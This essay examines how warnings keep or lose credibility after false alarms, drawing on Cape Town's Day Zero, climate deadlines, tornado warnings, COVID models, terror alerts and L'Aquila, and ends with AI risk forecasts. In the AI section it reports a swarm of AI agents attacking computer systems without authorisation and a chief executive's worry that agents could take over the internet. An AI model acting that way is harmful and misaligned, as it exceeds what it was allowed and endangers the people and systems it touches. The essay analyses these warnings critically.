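Day Zero could be an averted danger, because warnings can change water use, unlike the path of a tornado. The best evidence is how much water residents had saved over several years. The city's weekly average water use fell from 1,130 million litres a day in 2014 to about 523 million in February 2018. Saving 600 million litres a day for a year adds up to about 220 billion litres. The dams held 191 billion at the end of April 2018, and the shut-off level was roughly 125 billion, if the 924 billion litres they held in August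 2014 is close to their full capacity. Even if the true saving over the previous year was half as large, because the 2014 figure reflects a peak, the dams would have fallen well below the shut-off level without it.

But most of that saving came before the mayor's announcement in January, and some of it came before the city had adopted the name. Even if the drop from 600 to 520 million litres a day had happened overnight on 18 January, it would have saved less than 4 billion litres by 7 March, compared with the 10 billion litres that farmers gave the city. New restrictions, tariffs and lower pressure also account for some of the residents' saving, so the warning accounts for only part of it.

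The January warning was probably also overstated. The mayor said the city had reached "a point of no return" and that Day Zero was now very likely to come on 21 April. Zille later claimed that nobody could have accurately predicted the improvements, but Davis reports that several water experts had pointed out that farmers would finish taking their annual allocations at the end of January, which would remove almost half the demand on the supply system. A forecast that assumed January's decline would continue into April left out this foreseeable drop in demand.

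The later dates depended heavily on an assumption about rain. The city told CapeTowner (2018) that its July date was a worst case in which no rain fell all winter. Day Zero would not arrive until the winter of 2019 if residents met the savings target and as much rain fell as in 2017, a very dry year. Rainfall in March 2018 was below normal, according to *Day Zero water shut-off deferred in Cape Town* (2018), but April was wetter than average and May was near normal. The rain helped end the danger, but it came after the announcement that the taps would stay on.

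Residents therefore seem to have averted a real shortage by saving water for several years, although in January 2018 the city overstated how close the shortage was. Someone who remembers only the cancelled date could easily conclude that saving water had been unnecessary. Zille worried about this at the time and warned that complacency about water use was now the greatest risk.

### Dated climate predictions

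Predictions of climate disaster may take decades to check, whereas a city can check a forecast about its dams within months. By then, different people may be making and hearing the predictions. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse now?*, collected 79 predictions of climate catastrophe made since the first Earth Day in 1970. By the end of 2020, 48 of the predicted dates had passed without the catastrophe. About 43 per cent of the 79 gave no indication that the date was uncertain.

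The failure of all 48 is less informative than it looks. As Rode and Fischbeck point out, people can observe the outcome of an apocalyptic forecast only when it fails, because no one would survive a correct one. In the extreme case, a forecaster who gives human extinction a 5 per cent chance by some date will look wrong to everyone still alive after it. But the forecasters who named a date and admitted no uncertainty still gave the danger a higher probability than anyone could justify.

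Rode and Fischbeck also found that scientists mentioned uncertainty far more often than non-scientists did, and that forecasts which mentioned it had a smaller presence online. The public is therefore more likely to see the overconfident predictions, and may blame climate scientists for failed predictions made by politicians or campaigners. Rode told Labroots (2021) that repeated failures of apocalyptic forecasts can undermine trust in the underlying science. This is plausible, but the study recorded forecasts and their online presence and did not measure changes in trust.

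Many climate dates are deadlines for action rather than predictions of disaster. In 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, described how fast emissions would have to fall by 2030 to limit warming to 1.5°C. Campaigners and politicians turned this into a claim that the world had twelve years to save itself. Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues argued in *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous* (2019) that the IPCC should openly challenge this rhetoric.

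An expired deadline for action is particularly easy to misread. If emissions are still too high in 2030, the world will have missed the target, but conditions on 1 January 2031 will probably be much the same as the day before. Some people may conclude that the danger was imaginary, and others that it is too late to act. Either belief could reduce support for cutting emissions, although only the first would be a cry-wolf effect. If campaigners then announce a new deadline, they may keep the second group interested but confirm the first group's suspicions.

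In an experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, overstated forecasts lowered the amount people offered to pay for protection by about 8 per cent. This gives some idea of how a poor forecasting record affects private precautions, but support for a tax or a ban on petrol cars may not respond the same way, because people have strong political loyalties on such policies. A direct test would remind a random group of participants of a climate deadline that had passed, then ask all participants about the same policy.

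## What can a warner do to stay credible after a false alarm?

Much of the advice on staying credible after a false alarm concerns what warners say before anyone knows the outcome. Critics faulted Cape Town, for example, for naming an exact date for Day Zero. Warners can state a probability, admit how little they know, or issue specific alerts that expire. If the danger doesn't come, they can still explain why. Experiments support some of this advice, but much of it rests on practitioners' judgement.

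### Stating a probability

A forecaster who says that a tornado is coming is wrong if none comes, but one who gives a 10 per cent chance should expect no tornado nine times out of ten. For the listener in the earlier Bayesian example, a false alarm at 10 per cent would multiply the odds that the warner is informative by 0.9, and one at 90 per cent would multiply them by 0.1. An honest forecaster who says 10 per cent on ten separate occasions has about a one in three chance of seeing no tornado on any of them.

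The US National Weather Service has been planning to add probabilities to its tornado warnings. Ugarov (2023), in *Lives Saved versus Time Lost*, estimated the benefit of doing so. He asked people in tornado-prone states what they would do if they were at home at 7 p.m. and heard there was a given chance of a tornado within ten miles. In a postal survey, 60 per cent said they would take protective action at a 20 per cent chance, the lowest that survey offered. In an online survey, 59 per cent said they would act at 10 per cent. Ugarov calculated that an ordinary warning implies a chance of about 35 per cent, so many people said they would act at much lower probabilities than that.

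Ugarov combined these answers with estimates of how much sheltering helps and how often each probability would come up. He valued a life at $11.13 million. He valued time spent sheltering in two ways, first at $9.80 an hour for everyone and then at a separate rate for each group, inferred from that group's answers.

| Per year | No warnings | Ordinary warnings | Probabilistic warnings |
|---|---|---|---|
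| Expected deaths | 68.5 | 49.6 | 42.4 |
| Expected injuries | 976 | 607 | 569 |
| Cost of time, same rate for all | 0 | $157m | $165m |
| Cost of time, rates inferred from answers | 0 | $112m | $58m |
| Total cost, same rate for all | $872m | $776m | $700m |
| Total cost, rates inferred from answers | $872m | $732m | $593m |

Probabilistic warnings would save about seven more lives a year and between $76 million and $139 million. The extra lives would be saved mainly by warnings issued when the probability is too low to trigger an ordinary one. The $139 million figure assumes that people who find sheltering a great nuisance would not shelter when the probability is low.

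These figures depend on what people said they would do, and only about 7 per cent of the addresses in the postal sample produced a reply. Ugarov also counts people who would only look for more information as protected, because he assumes they would take shelter as the tornado approached. He assumes that warnings reduce deaths by 35 per cent because they seem to reduce injuries by that much, although the research he draws on did not detect an effect on deaths. Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues (2021) made a similar comparison for businesses in *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather*. Ugarov reports that they found savings of $1.3 billion to $5.6 billion a year in the Dallas area alone, but he objects that they treated all forecast probabilities as equally common, which makes forecasters look much more confident than they can be.

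Ugarov's estimate leaves out any cry-wolf effect, which is a bigger gap for the question of credibility. It assumes that people respond to every 20 per cent forecast as if it were their first. Only 2.5 per cent of the forecasts would put the chance above 50 per cent, and Ugarov recommends issuing them at 10 or even 5 per cent, so people would hear many more warnings that the event doesn't follow. They might accept these as honest forecasts of a small chance, or they might stop listening.

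In LeClerc and Joslyn's road-salting experiment, stating the chance of freezing improved both compliance and decisions. PreventionWeb's *The impact of probabilistic tornado warnings on risk perceptions and responses* describes two further experiments, which compared five probabilistic formats with the map outline the National Weather Service now uses. People understood the probabilistic formats better. Understanding a warning is different from trusting it, but people who take "10 per cent" to mean "it will happen" get no benefit from the number.

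Giving probabilities makes a warning less urgent. When warnings included them, more of Ugarov's respondents said they would monitor the threat and take shelter only when it was close, which is sensible if they notice it in time. Probabilities also help less with restrictions, because a government that publishes a 10 per cent chance of an epidemic must still either close the schools or leave them open. Parents who believe the 10 per cent figure may still think it too low to justify closing them.

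### Admitting uncertainty early

Weather forecasters can calculate probabilities because they have seen thousands of storms, but in spring 2020 epidemiologists had only a few months of data on a new virus. *Model uncertainty, the COVID-19 pandemic, and the science-policy interface*, a later paper, says that influential models from Imperial College London and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation greatly exaggerated outcomes such as daily deaths. Some critics were angrier about how the uncertainty was presented than about the errors.

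Kreps and Kriner (2020), in *Model uncertainty, political contestation, and public trust in science*, tested different ways of talking about COVID-19 models in five survey experiments on more than 6,000 Americans. Cornell University's summary of the research, *Sensational COVID-19 communication erodes confidence in science* (2020), reports that messages emphasising the worst projections raised support for using models to guide policy by 21 per cent. Most of the gain came from people who knew less about science. But Kreps and Kriner also found that later reversals in projections can offset the gain from playing down uncertainty, or even reduce trust in science. Sounding certain may therefore make a warner less trusted later, even if it persuades people at first.

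Emphasising uncertainty also reduced trust in some contexts. This seems to conflict with Kreps's advice in Cornell's summary that leaders can acknowledge uncertainty without undermining confidence. Perhaps dwelling on uncertainty reduces trust, while mentioning it does not. Kreps told PsyPost, in *Democratic criticism of COVID-19 models but not Republican criticism erodes public trust* (2020), that scientists should describe models as simplifications and as their best estimate.

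Doubts may do the most damage when they come from a warner's own side. After reading a quotation in which Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, criticised COVID-19 models, people were 13 per cent less supportive of using them to guide reopening, and their support for science in general also fell. Criticism from Republicans made no difference, apparently because people expected it.

In *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty*, Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns followed the same people from a first estimate to its revision, which Kreps and Kriner's experiments did not do. In December 2020, they gave 2,165 UK residents an estimate of either the effectiveness of a hypothetical COVID-19 vaccine or its rate of serious side effects. Some participants saw a single figure, some saw the figure with a range around it, and some also read why an exact figure was impossible. Later in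 the survey, participants learned that the actual figure was at the pessimistic end of the range. For side effects, the rate rose from 2 to 6 in 10,000.

Giving a range did not make people less willing to have the vaccine. The only drawback was that people who read both the range and the explanation rated the vaccine's safety 0.16 points lower on a seven-point scale. After the bad news about effectiveness, people who had seen a range were more willing to be vaccinated than people who had seen a single figure. For side effects, the difference was in the same direction but not quite statistically significant. People who had seen a range were also more likely to say that the update was what they had expected, and Stedtnitz and colleagues think this explains why they were more willing to be vaccinated.

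The protection was modest, partly because average willingness fell by only 0.14 points after the update, which left little damage to prevent. The update also stayed inside the range, so the experiment cannot show what happens when the outcome falls outside it, as it often does when forecasters are overconfident.

The experiment also tested only bad news, whereas a false alarm means the danger was smaller than predicted. The same reasoning should apply, because someone who has heard "between 5,000 and 200,000 deaths" should not feel deceived by 8,000, but the experiment did not test this. The closest evidence about restrictions is a study by Daoust and Bastien, cited by Stedtnitz and colleagues. It found that showing a range around projected COVID-19 deaths changed neither trust in the statistics nor support for preventive measures.

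Other research suggests that admitting uncertainty is most likely to backfire when the uncertainty comes from disagreement among experts. People also react worse to vague words than to a numerical range. But in one experiment, people were less willing to act on climate change if they saw the probability of extreme weather as a range. If a range is so wide that anything could happen, the warner will never be wrong but gives nobody a reason to act.

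### Explaining afterwards

If explaining a false alarm helps, it does so by changing whom or what people blame. Someone who hears that a storm was rotating but never produced a tornado can conclude that the forecasters saw something real. If a technician set off a siren by mistake, people who are told so can be annoyed about the siren and still believe the next forecast. Without an explanation, people may blame both failures on incompetence or deceit.

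Mackie's briefing note, *False Alarms and Near Misses*, advises agencies to tell the public why each false alarm happened. Mackie claims that people who understand the reason will usually be no less responsive to the next warning, and may also tolerate repeated false alarms. The note cites no experiment for this, so the claim is best read as a specialist's judgement. Mileti and Peek similarly advise treating false alarms as opportunities.

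After the mistaken missile alert in Hawaii, officials took more than half an hour to issue a correction, then held news conferences at which they sympathised with residents and promised to hold people to account. In the Canadian magazine Policy Options, risk communication specialists John Rainford and Josh Greenberg urged them to go further and use the alert as a "teachable moment". They argued that people seldom think about emergencies, so officials should use the attention while they have it. The argument is plausible, but they offered no evidence that this approach works.

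Some experiments offer indirect evidence. LeClerc's review of automatic alarms reported that people tolerate more false alarms when they can tell what caused them. In Stedtnitz and colleagues' experiment, however, adding an explanation had little effect beyond that of the range alone, though the explanation came before the bad news and addressed the uncertainty rather than the error. A direct test would cost little. Researchers could take a forecasting game like LeClerc and Joslyn's, explain the false alarms to half the players, and compare how the two groups respond to the next warning.

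Explaining a false alarm also draws attention to a failure people would otherwise have missed. If the National Weather Service announced and explained every false tornado warning, people would learn that false alarms are much more common than most of Trainor and colleagues' respondents thought. This would be more honest and might be worth it, but it could lower trust at first.

An explanation can also sound like an excuse, especially when the warner claims that the warning averted the danger. Sceptics about Y2K and Day Zero did not accept that claim, although it was partly true both times. A warner is more convincing if they said in advance what would count as success. If Cape Town had announced in January how much later Day Zero would fall at each level of water use, residents could have checked the city's explanation in March.

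### Specific alerts that expire

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government introduced the Homeland Security Advisory System in 2002, with five colours from green for a low risk of terrorism to red for a severe one. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, the government never lowered the level to green or blue, so yellow was in practice the minimum. In 2006, when British police uncovered a plot to blow up airliners bound for the United States, the US government raised the level for aviation to red and then reduced it to orange. Three years later it had not changed the level again (Associated Press, 2009). The Department of Homeland Security's web page *Homeland Security Advisory System* (November 2010) still shows yellow for the country and orange for airlines.

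People can't tell from a permanent yellow alert whether today is more dangerous than yesterday, or what they should do. The security specialist Bruce Schneier argued in *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* (2009) that an alert is ineffective if it creates vague dread without giving people anything to do about it. Rainford and Greenberg think hardly anyone was paying attention by the end, because people adapt to a constant threat.

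In 2009 the US homeland security secretary, Janet Napolitano, ordered a review of the colour-coded terror alert system by a task force of 17 politicians, police executives and security experts from both parties. Truthdig's *Terror Alerts Stuck on Yellow* quotes the task force's report as finding "indifference" to the system at best and a "disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. According to a press report on BanderasNews (2009), many public commenters associated the colours only with airports, and one said their only benefit was to give comedians material.

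The task force thought that a national warning system was still worth having, but recommended several changes:

- three levels instead of five, with clearer definitions, as *Report Recommends Simpler Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009) records
- a lower normal level, called "guarded", in place of "elevated"
- written criteria for issuing an alert, and supporting information for the public with each one
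- a dedicated staff, which the system had never had, according to the extracts on Security Debrief

The panel that reviewed the US government's colour-coded terrorism alerts could not agree on whether to keep the colours, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security*. In 2011 the government replaced them with the National Terrorism Advisory System, which issues alerts only about particular threats and gives each one an end date.

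By May 2015 it had not issued a single one. Grossman (2015), in *The Problem of Warning*, describes it as silent since its inception. Over the same period two men bombed the Boston Marathon, in April 2013. Officials who wait for specific information cannot warn about a plot they have not detected, so the new system avoided false alarms by saying nothing. (The department added general bulletins about terrorist trends in December 2015.)

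It is unclear how much of the public's indifference came from the unchanging colours, because memories of 2001 were also fading and critics had complained that the Bush administration used the alerts for political purposes. The evidence is limited to jokes, volunteered comments and experts' opinions, and no one seems to have measured whether people behaved differently on yellow and orange days. People may also have stopped noticing the colours but still believed the government.

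End dates can also cause problems. An authority that lets an alert expire after nothing has happened at least admits that the danger is over for now, but one that keeps renewing the alert is in effect postponing its warning. An end date on a restriction also leads people to expect it to end then, so an extension can disappoint them, as in Italy's lockdown.

### L'Aquila and the opposite mistake

Some of these remedies push warners toward never warning, which would prevent false alarms but can go wrong, as it did in the Italian city of L'Aquila. Small earthquakes had been shaking the area for months, and by March 2009 residents were alarmed. On 31 March the national commission on major risks met to assess the tremors. Officials told the public that a dangerous shock was very unlikely. On 6 April a magnitude 6.3 earthquake killed 309 people. Demichelis and Ongaro (2024), in *Public understanding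 and scientific uncertainty*, write that the reassurance led many people to stay in their homes.

The officials may have been right that a large earthquake was unlikely. Most swarms of small earthquakes end without one, so a warning would probably have been a false alarm. Their mistake was to promise that no large earthquake would come when they could only say that one was unlikely. Sandman (2012), a risk communication specialist, writes, "If you can't predict an earthquake, you can't predict not-an-earthquake either." He also blames the scientists at the meeting who let the reassurance stand and overrode the caution that local people had learned from centuries of living on a fault line.

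People were unprepared for other reasons besides the reassurance. Marincioni and Appiotti surveyed residents for *Perception and communication of seismic risk* and found that they had thought the risk low and trusted their houses without good reason, despite the area's long history of earthquakes. Officials had not told them plainly that earthquakes are unpredictable or that many of the old buildings were dangerous. Both statements would have been true whether or not an earthquake followed, so neither could have become a false alarm.

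In September 2011 four scientists, two engineers and a government official went on trial for manslaughter over about a tenth of the deaths in the L'Aquila earthquake, as Times Higher Education's *Lessons from the L'Aquila earthquake* recounts. The court convicted all seven in October 2012. Two years later an appeal court acquitted everyone except the official, whose sentence it reduced. Vincenzo Vittorini, a doctor who had lost his wife and daughter and led the victims' association, rejected the view of many scientists that the case was an attack on science. In Scientific American's *Italian Seismologists on Trial-for Failing to Communicate Well?*, he said everyone knew nobody could have predicted the earthquake, and that the families had wanted "clearer information on risks" so that they could decide for themselves.

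American tornado forecasters may have made a smaller shift in the same direction. Ugarov cites research showing that they warned of about 70 per cent of tornadoes in 2011 but only about 50 per cent in 2016, although their skill had not declined. The most likely explanation is that they had become more reluctant to warn, which reduces false alarms but means more tornadoes strike without warning. Simmons and Sutter's estimates in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* suggest that this trade-off would not have saved lives in the period they studied.

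In LeClerc and Joslyn's experiment, false alarms harmed trust more than failures to warn did, but participants lost only imaginary money when no warning came. When forecasters fail to warn of a disaster that kills hundreds of people, the bereaved may want them imprisoned. Fear of legal action therefore gives officials a reason to warn too much, as it gave managers a reason to overspend on Y2K.

Misses and false alarms also seem to have opposite effects on precautions. In an experiment by Hembach-Stunden and colleagues, many missed events led people to offer more for protection, with or without a warning. A missed disaster may therefore reduce trust in the warner somewhat but still make the public more willing to accept the next restriction, because people no longer rely on official reassurance.

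## Have warnings about AI been overstated or postponed?

Few of the best-known warnings about AI gave both a date and a probability. None of the catastrophes they described was due before December 2026, so it is too early to call them false alarms. Critics have a stronger case that some warnings made the danger sound closer than the evidence supported. But forecasters have also erred in the other direction, and several brought their dates forward during 2026.

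### Who warns about AI

People can in principle learn how often America's tornado warnings are right, because one weather service issues them. This is harder with warnings about AI, which come from companies, campaigners and researchers who often disagree.

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could write convincing paragraphs, and withheld the full version for fear of misuse (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019). In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, published an open letter asking AI companies to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. Two months later hundreds of researchers and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI.

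In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story about the arrival of superintelligence, or AI far more capable than any human. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, had left OpenAI the year before. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by one of the co-authors, summarises the story.

Warnings multiplied in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and said that AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade (TechRadar, *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*). Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within roughly ten years at 10 per cent (Jones, 2026, *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*). *We Must Pace the Frontier*, by Anthropic's chief executive (Amodei, 2026), called on the whole industry to slow down.

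Governments are divided over the warnings, sometimes internally. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to hold China back. Yet in June Trump's Commerce Department had ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its two newest models, citing national security, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI*. In early December the US government and eight technology companies urged a rapid change to stronger encryption, which Mowshowitz's AI newsletter, *AI #197*, treats as a response to what AI can now do. American officials seem more willing to act on a specific danger than to accept the general warning.

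### What the warnings predicted

| Warning | Danger | By when | Probability given | Wrong by December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | Fake news, impersonation, spam | No date | None | Looks overstated for GPT-2 itself |
| Pause letter, March 2023 | Loss of control, among others | No date | None | No, but perhaps early |
| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Extinction | No date | None | No |
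| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superintelligence, and extinction in one ending | Early 2028, then 2030 | 2027 the likeliest single year for human-level AI | Not yet due |
| Coxon, September 2026 | Everyone killed | End of the decade | None ("could") | Not yet due |
| Hubinger, September 2026 | Everyone killed | About 2036 | 10% | Not yet due |
| Amodei, September 2026 | AI agents able to take over the internet | March to September 2027 | None (a "worry") | Not yet due |

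People often recall that OpenAI called GPT-2 too dangerous to release. OpenAI feared that people would use the model to write misleading news, impersonate others, and produce spam and abuse. It called its decision to withhold the full model an experiment and admitted that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today". According to MIT Technology Review, it published a version 8 per cent of the full size in February and one about a quarter of the size in May. It released the whole model in November.

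By late summer OpenAI had found no malicious uses of the versions it had released. *How to Share Dangerous AI* reports that OpenAI also knew of five other groups that had replicated the full model. Withholding the model therefore did not stop skilled people from building their own, and probably averted little harm. OpenAI was right that the technology would make fake content cheaper, but writers disagree about whether this has led to much more propaganda. Astral Codex Ten listed a rise in AI propaganda among the predictions that had not come true by April 2025, while others consider AI misinformation a serious problem already.

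The two 2023 documents are even harder to check against events. The pause letter asked whether people should risk losing control of civilisation, but did not say that the next model would cause this. The extinction statement says only that reducing the risk should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. That judgment could be mistaken, but no single event would prove it wrong.

The companies went on to train more powerful models and no catastrophe followed, which suggests that the letter was early. Amodei agrees that a pause "made little sense" at the time, because the models were too weak to act coherently in the world or deceive anyone much, so researchers could not have learned a great deal from studying them. His objection is to the timing rather than to the claim of danger. Someone who thought in 2023 that safety research or an international agreement would take many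 years could still have had good reason to start then.

*AI 2027* is much more specific. In its story, AI programs that write software begin to speed up AI research in 2027, reach human level around mid-year and become superintelligent by early 2028. In one of two endings, they kill everyone in 2030. The title made this look like a forecast for 2027, and the authors later added a clarification at the top, quoted in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. They had considered 2027 the most likely single year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most mental work as well as people can, but their median dates ran from 2028 to 2032.

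The difference between the most likely year and the median is easy to miss. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 20 per cent chance of arriving in 2027, 15 per cent in 2028, 10 per cent in 2029 and 5 per cent in 2030, with the rest spread thinly over later decades. The most likely single year is 2027, but the forecaster sees an 80 per cent chance that AGI will arrive in another year or never, and the median is the end of 2030. A reader who remembers only the title will probably count an uneventful 2027 as a failure, although the authors put most of their probability on later years and had explained this from the start in a footnote.

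Amodei's warning has the nearest deadline. That summer, a large group of AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves, attacked computer systems without authorisation. After the incident, Amodei worried that in 6 to 12 months such a swarm "could be capable of taking over the entire internet", and he thought the damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars. He was predicting what agents might be able to do, so only tests of the models could settle whether he was right. If the internet still works in September 2027, that would not show that agents couldn't have taken it over.

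Amodei also wants the industry to slow down, which could prevent the capability from arriving on time. If it does and nothing happens, people could argue about whether he exaggerated the danger or helped avert it, as they did about Y2K.

### Forecasts that moved both ways

The AI Futures Project has published repeated revisions of its forecasts, so its record is unusually easy to follow. It now tracks several milestones. One is the automated coder, an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. A later one is the superhuman AI researcher, the equivalent for the company's research staff.

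| Published | Forecast | Change |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI most likely in 2027, with medians from 2028 to 2032 | – |
| December 2025 | Automated coder in May 2031, superintelligence in July 2034 | Later |
| April 2026 | Automated coder in mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median, previously late 2029) | Earlier |
| August 2026 | Even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029 (Kokotajlo) | Slightly earlier |
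| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher probably in 2027 (all the authors) | Much earlier |

The December 2025 revision made headlines around the world. Croatia's tportal posed the postponement as a question in *AI apokalipsa se odgađa?* ("Is the AI apocalypse being postponed?"), while Bulgaria's Dnes.bg stated it as fact in *Унищожаването на човечеството от изкуствения интелект се отлага* ("The destruction of humanity by artificial intelligence is postponed"). The new forecast gave no date for the end of humanity. According to Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, Kokotajlo had made the milder claim that things were going somewhat slower than in *AI 2027*. He wrote that his group's dates, already later than 2027 when it published the story, were now a little later still.

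The forecasters revised their estimate more than a year before the original date, so this was not strictly a postponed warning. 一色 (2026), in *AGIは2031年、ASIは2034年に来る？*, explains that the new model took more account of physical limits such as electricity, data centres and the supply of chips. Revising a forecast for such reasons is good practice, but people who read only headlines can mistake it for making excuses after a failure.

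Within months the forecast dates began to move earlier again. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) explained in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI had got better at programming faster than they had expected. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) shortened the forecast slightly in August in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. These changes got no headlines like January's in the same outlets, whose reports covered only the delay.

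The largest revision followed a report by METR, an independent group that measures AI capabilities. METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and concluded that, as of October 2026, the company was improving its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. According to Rodriguez's *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR attributed about 80 per cent of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of its own AI for research. If so, AI was speeding up research five months ahead of the schedule in *AI 2027*, according to *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). By November, the story therefore looked too slow on this measure, although it had looked too fast in January.

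METR's estimate ranged widely, from 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace, and it measured progress on tasks that are easy to score, whereas real work is messier. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. He finds that the tasks AI reliably completes are much shorter than the extrapolations imply, and that this gap widened between June and October. The two findings conflict less than they seem to, because METR studied Anthropic, which had not published comparable data on real use. Benchmark scores can also start improving twice as fast while people still find that the system can't finish a complicated job.

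Even people who worry about AI disagree about how far to bring their forecasts forward. Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Eli Lifland, an AI Futures forecaster, shifted his median for a superhuman AI researcher from about 2030 to 2027, and feared that humanity might lose control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Mowshowitz puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 below 50 per cent, and warns against plans that fail if the crucial events take longer.

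A broader panel expects AGI to take much longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) surveyed AI experts and people with a record of accurate forecasting in April and May. It defined AGI as a system that outperforms nearly all professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree such a system existed before 2100. If it did come, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25 per cent chance by 2039. Multiplying the 80 and 25 per cent gives an overall chance of roughly one in five by 2039. By contrast, Lifland and colleagues put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

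They cannot both be well calibrated. The panel answered before METR's report and seems to have been too cautious about the short term. Its experts expected that by the end of 2026 the best AI would succeed 80 per cent of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR reported a model that had reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. METR's own staff had made the same kind of mistake by not expecting AI to speed up research substantially, as Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. A forecaster can underestimate progress on software benchmarks and still be right that replacing lawyers and accountants will take decades, but these recent errors don't support the idea that AI forecasts always exaggerate.

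### The case that the warners cried wolf

The neuroscientist Gary Marcus makes the most damaging version of the charge, because his doesn't depend on a predicted date having passed. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he argues that people who announced the imminent arrival of AGI in order to slow AI down have sped it up instead. By treating AI companies' products as nearly world-changing, they gave the companies free publicity, helped make them rich, and persuaded governments that the technology was vital to national survival. Marcus thinks this is one reason why Pete Hegseth, the US defence secretary, pressed Anthropic so hard to let the military use its models for surveillance and autonomous weapons. In his view, the exaggerated warnings also distracted people from fraud, misinformation and faked pornography. He fears that nobody will listen when real AGI does arrive.

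Marcus wants much more work on AI safety and says that even 10 or 20 years would not be long. He argues that exaggeration wastes the attention that a real warning will need.

Marcus's argument is serious, but its causal claims are hard to check. The companies had products that hundreds of millions of people wanted to try, and governments had military and commercial reasons to want AI whatever campaigners said. Marcus offers no way to tell how much the warnings contributed. There is some evidence for his view, though. According to Palladium, early warnings by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, helped inspire the founders of several leading AI companies.

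Some of Marcus's own doubts also now look wrong. In summer 2025 he wrote that he was hard-pressed to find any domain in which language models truly act without human intervention. A year later, agents were attacking computers that nobody had told them to attack. His main claim, that forecasts of AGI within two or three years were absurd, can be tested by 2028.

In his Palladium essay, Ben Landau-Taylor criticizes how warnings spread. He says specialists describe an extreme possibility and state their assumptions carefully, so nobody can prove them wrong. Activists and journalists then repeat the story without the caveats, and the specialists happily lend it their authority. He thinks the public waits 20 or 30 years for a predicted apocalypse before losing interest. If people began to take AI seriously as a threat with ChatGPT in 2022, they would lose interest between 2042 and 2052.

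His account of how caveats get lost fits *AI 2027* and Rode and Fischbeck's finding that climate forecasts which admitted uncertainty were less visible online. The figure of 20 or 30 years is only his reading of history. He also counts industrial pollution among the failed apocalypses, although he says that wealthy countries solved the problem by mandating filters and waste treatment in the 1970s. That sounds more like a danger that restrictions did much to avert than a false alarm.

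An older essay from the Washington think tank CSIS, *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, has a similar weakness. In it, James Lewis, a technology specialist at CSIS, calls fear of AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. One of his examples is a pundit who said in 2019 that the next pandemic would kill tens of millions, whereas Lewis puts the Covid-19 death toll at 7 million. That figure counts only recorded deaths. The World Health Organization has estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million extra deaths in 2020 and 2021 alone, so the pundit was much closer than Lewis allows.

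As with the failed climate predictions, only survivors can compile such lists. Past survival is some evidence that people exaggerate such dangers, but it is weak evidence about whether a new technology with different properties is safe.

The charge resurfaced strongly after Coxon resigned. Jones, writing for the British campaign Pull the Plug, calls the warnings "criti-hype", meaning criticism that advertises a technology's power. He complains that Coxon had offered little detail about how AI would kill everyone, and that journalists repeated round numbers without asking for evidence. He says the public can no longer tell warnings of a real catastrophe from promotion by a company about to sell shares. Yet Jones says that the threat is real, naming AI that builds biological weapons or attacks critical infrastructure, and his campaign organises marches against AI companies. Like the farmers'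 representative in Cape Town who said that the city had cried wolf, he wants people to take the danger more seriously.

He was right that the public learns very little from a bare "10 per cent". He also wrote on 8 October that there was no evidence that AI was improving itself. METR's report, published about a month later, found a good deal of evidence that AI was helping to improve AI, though people were still directing the work.

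### What the warners reply

Defenders of the warnings point out that critics rarely quote a prediction of an AI catastrophe whose date has passed. Critics tend to quote a proposed restriction and treat it as a prediction of what would happen without it. But under the cost-loss rule, someone can reasonably ask for a restriction while thinking that the disaster will probably not come.

Even if Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate is right, there is a 90 per cent chance that people will still be alive in 2036, so their survival would not prove him wrong. By the same arithmetic as for tornado forecasts, ten uneventful years should lower an undecided listener's confidence in him only from 50 to about 47 per cent, and one quiet year should barely change it.

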